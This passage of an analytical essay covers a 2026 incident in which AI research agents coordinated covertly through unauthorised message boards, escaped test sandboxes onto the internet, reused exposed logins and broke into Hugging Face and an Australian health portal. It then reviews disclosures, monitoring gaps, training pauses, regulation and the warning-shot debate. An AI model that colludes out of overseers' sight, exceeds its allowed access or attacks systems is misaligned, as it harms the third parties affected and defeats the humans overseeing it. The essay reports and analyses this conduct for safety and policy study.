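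| 6 July | OpenAI brought a rebuilt store online, which erased the board | The leaders handling the incident did not realise that the board existed |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarted the tests, and agents got back onto the internet and started a new board | Nobody until 19 July |

On 26 May, six weeks before the attack, agents in an unrelated research run found six Hugging Face logins that users had left exposed, and used them to build a relay on Hugging Face's site that could fetch other web pages. OpenAI has no evidence of a connection with the break-in that Hugging Face later disclosed. But anyone who had reviewed the run at the time would have known that agents might look for exposed logins and use them on Hugging Face.

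The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is the hardest to explain, because the staff who made it already knew that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI has not given a reason. Staff may have seen an alarm about a network scan as a sign that the test was working, since a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking.

In July, security staff treated the problem as a flaw in the store's software. They removed a login that all the agents had shared, blocked the route to administrator access and reported the flaw to the store's developer, JFrog. OpenAI then believed it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). But the repair didn't change the impossible tasks or the model, which had learned to look for help from other agents. Agents reached the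 internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about a day after the tests restarted. OpenAI had kept a copy of the old store's files, so staff might have found the erased messages if they had known to look.

At least three groups of staff each knew part of what was happening. The May team had seen the message board and the internet access, the June responders had linked a board to a hacking test, and the July responders had found that somebody controlled the store. OpenAI says some of these signals "should have triggered an earlier response" and is still reviewing why they did not. It says this was partly because the agents' behaviour did not fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents, so no team was clearly responsible for dealing with it.

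Some people at OpenAI probably knew about the German wiki as well. collusion.wiki counted visits to the wiki from 33 internet addresses linked to the company on 26 June, the same day other agents took control of the software store. Its investigators infer that OpenAI had discovered the agents' posts there, because activity had collapsed a day after the first such visit. If they are right, the company knew of two unauthorised message boards more than a week before it restarted the tests.

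The agents wrote in English, and nobody needed to work out a hidden motive to see that they were cooperating without permission. But these events are easier to connect afterwards than they were at the time, when staff were dealing with many other faults.

### Who told the public, and when

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were involved and said so publicly the day after. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

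The earlier signs took longer to emerge. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first described the May notes in early August, at a conference in Las Vegas. The full technical report followed on 26 August and did not mention the wiki. OpenAI confirmed the wiki case only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

OpenAI has since published more cases of misbehaving agents. By 16 October it had described 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). People affected by an incident could still wait months to hear about it. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely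 unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail about the attack. Europe has reporting rules, but they may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI never planned to release that model, and a law that applies only to products would not cover the many experimental models that companies run internally.

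One company's disclosure can lead others to check their own records. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also broken into real systems during tests. But voluntary disclosure tends to penalise careful companies, because one that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds may look more dangerous than a rival that never searches.

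In July, METR proposed that AI companies keep a systematic record of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks these researchers need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved, and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the misconduct disappeared. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

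The outside investigation of the July attack fell well short of that, since the investigators could not run the main model. METR says OpenAI's own inquiry was also outside their scope, so they could not independently establish why the May and June signs had led to no action. The work was at least partly independent, since the published findings were embarrassing to OpenAI and differed from its own account of the agents' motives, although one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that it was not independent at all because OpenAI could remove material it disliked.

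Such investigations also matter because people will not accept expensive measures if the harm might have been an accident. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls for more research on "model forensics", which tries to establish whether a model caused harm by mistake or on purpose. This was fairly easy to establish for the July agents, because they wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds and then attacked it.

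### What the companies changed

OpenAI made the largest changes. On 25 July it stopped all use and training of the research model and models derived from it. It then paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. This addresses a cause of the July swarm that stronger barriers would not remove.

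The attack was only one reason for the pause, because OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. Fortune (2026) reports that the policy already committed the company to pausing development at that level, and that OpenAI described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI might therefore have paused some training in August even if its agents had never attacked anyone. The wider monitoring of tests is easier to attribute to the attack, because it fills the gap that the attack exposed.

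Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In October, however, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it explains in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic did respond to the incidents, but the response was narrow because it did not slow the development of new models.

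On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Nearly 1,400 people signed, by Platformer's count, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The timing suggests that the attack helped prompt the letter, but the letter was mainly about AI systems that automate AI research, which had worried many researchers before July.

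According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he would support much stronger rules if there were "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". In September 2026 he called for a slowdown. His November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. It also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. One would expect this change in his position if warnings can persuade people, although AI's growing role in AI research may have influenced him as much as the incidents did.

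David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He was accusing leading companies of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. Some investors had made the same complaint about the July letter, though they conceded that AI might cause power cuts and uncontrolled cyber-attacks. The charge fits Amodei's proposal for compulsory assessments better than his proposal for a waiting period. An assessment that costs $10 million is a much bigger burden for a company with revenue of $100 million than for one with $50 billion. But the waiting period would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including his own.

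### What governments did

Interest in regulation was already growing before the attack, though the incidents may have sped it up. Bracy's *AI risks are here* describes a shift towards a "regulatory spring", with governments paying more attention to concrete dangers, particularly in cybersecurity.

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate AI by 4 December 2026, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain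 harms to outsiders.

A requirement to get approval before release would not by itself have applied to the OpenAI research model involved in the July attack, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. Evaluators inside the company might have heard about the message board in May, but only if they had access to research runs as well as finished products.

President Trump's statements about AI were inconsistent. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

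The table separates what the incidents probably caused from what was already under way.

| Response | Already under way | Probable effect of the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | Its policy required a pause if Astra was dangerous enough | Added urgency and led to wider monitoring |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Concern about automated AI research | May have brought in signatories |
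| Amodei's proposals | He had said that stronger evidence would justify stronger rules | Supplied some of that evidence |
| Anthropic's suspension of internet access | Nothing comparable | Main cause |
| Proposals in Congress | Growing interest in regulation | Unclear |
| Trump's task force | Unclear | Unclear |

### Soares's case against relying on warning shots

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2022) predicted that warnings would achieve little. He treated the COVID pandemic as a practice run. In gain-of-function research, some scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Soares thought that banning the riskiest work should have been easy after a pandemic that killed millions, because few researchers do it and no large industry depends on it. Yet governments kept funding it. He expected an even weaker response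 to AI, because AI companies have far more money at stake and the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is more abstract.

Soares considered two replies. The first was that AI might go well without governments doing very much, which he found hard to understand. The second was that advisers who worried about pandemics were too junior in 2020 and might have more influence in the next crisis. He had some sympathy with this but doubted that even senior advisers make much difference.

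Readers offered counterexamples, including the preparations for the Y2K computer bug and the American programme that secured Soviet nuclear weapons. One argued that COVID is a single case, and that a government can fail at one problem and handle a harder one well. Another pointed out that campaigners normally expect major legislation to take six to ten years. On that scale, Soares judged the response to COVID too early, and five months after the July attack would also be too early to judge Congress.

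Past nuclear accidents also suggest that preparation matters more than the size of the shock. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, countries agreed two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months, largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and included both sides in the Cold War. The smaller accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 produced no treaty, but it led American nuclear companies to set up a body that inspected their plants, which became a model for an international one after Chernobyl. The incidents of 2026 could help in the same way if they lead to institutions that are ready for a worse incident.

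Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the pessimistic case in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They contrast AI companies with NASA, which traced the probable causes of the fatal Apollo 1 fire to particular wires and materials and then changed its spacecraft. When a model misbehaves, they argue, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. OpenAI did better in August, when it traced some of the agents' habits to rewards in training. But it has not published an experiment in which removing those rewards eliminated the behaviour.

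They also expect disagreement about what any warning means. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes a comment by the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A warning comes before anything terrible has happened, so a sceptic can always call it a minor bug. Something similar happened in 2026, when some commentators described the July attack as the start of a machine civilisation and others described it as a badly secured test.

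*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists what an event needs to produce a strong response. People must feel its effects, it must surprise them, and they must blame AI for it. It must also turn them against further AI development, and somebody must have a workable policy ready. The July attack met some of these conditions. It was sudden, and OpenAI admitted its agents were responsible. But no member of the public lost electricity, money or medical care, and few people outside the industry would have noticed any effect. Cyber-attacks also give companies a reason to build stronger AI for defence. OpenAI now expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

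The best case for optimism comes from an August 2026 essay in the newsletter The Real AI, also called *Warning shots*. It argues that smaller shocks and open letters can be enough, because most people have overlooked the danger rather than rejected it. It adds that politicians should treat an AI catastrophe like the threat of war, because it might kill them too, whereas they could survive most earlier disasters. The argument depends on politicians believing in the danger, but Trump made his "hoax" remark almost two months after OpenAI had disclosed the attack. One reader objected that vivid experiences change people's minds more than arguments do.

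Another essay titled *Warning shots* gives an example of a vivid event that prompted action without killing anyone. Americans already knew about Soviet science before the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, but the launch made them take it seriously. By 1959, the US National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. However, it is harder to persuade people to slow a race down, as a warning about AI may require, than to spend more to win one, as the US did after Sputnik.

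Events in 2026 support Soares's view of governments more than his view of companies. In 2022, a reader of his essay cited a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That now looks too low, even though some signatories of the July letter had been worried for years. Companies also accepted real costs and delays. But nobody outside the companies could yet require these measures, and a company could reverse its own once public attention moved on.

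### What would count as an adequate response?

An adequate response would first mean that somebody stopped the next unauthorised group in time. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to check a severe alert. That makes about an hour in total, whereas the July agents took nearly 13 hours to get from their first foothold at Hugging Face to administrator access. OpenAI also plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate, which would have covered what its team saw in May.

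A company could check whether such rules work by planting a fake message board in one of its own tests and timing how long someone takes to stop the run. The response time will depend partly on how common false alarms are. If a test launches 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one in 10,000, staff will get two false alarms. At one in 100, they will get 200 and will probably start to ignore the alerts.

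Faster alarms would not remove the agents' reasons for cheating. Cotra told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that relying on better-secured tests is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. A developer would also have to show that its next models no longer seek unapproved help when they get stuck, including in situations they do not recognise as tests.

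Outsiders need enough information to check these claims. A law could require companies to report serious incidents within days, whether or not they plan to release the model, and to tell the victims first. That would have given the Australian government months of extra warning. The law could also require companies to preserve the models involved in a form that investigators can run safely. OpenAI restricted access to its research model for good security reasons, but it told the METR investigators that even its own researchers could no longer use it.

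Finally, the rules would have to apply to every leading company, since one that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals. Cotra called for rules enforced "uniformly and fairly", but by December 2026 the United States had none. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028. Cotra expected agents to be capable of setting up a lasting, hidden deployment inside an AI company by about February 2027, more than a year earlier.
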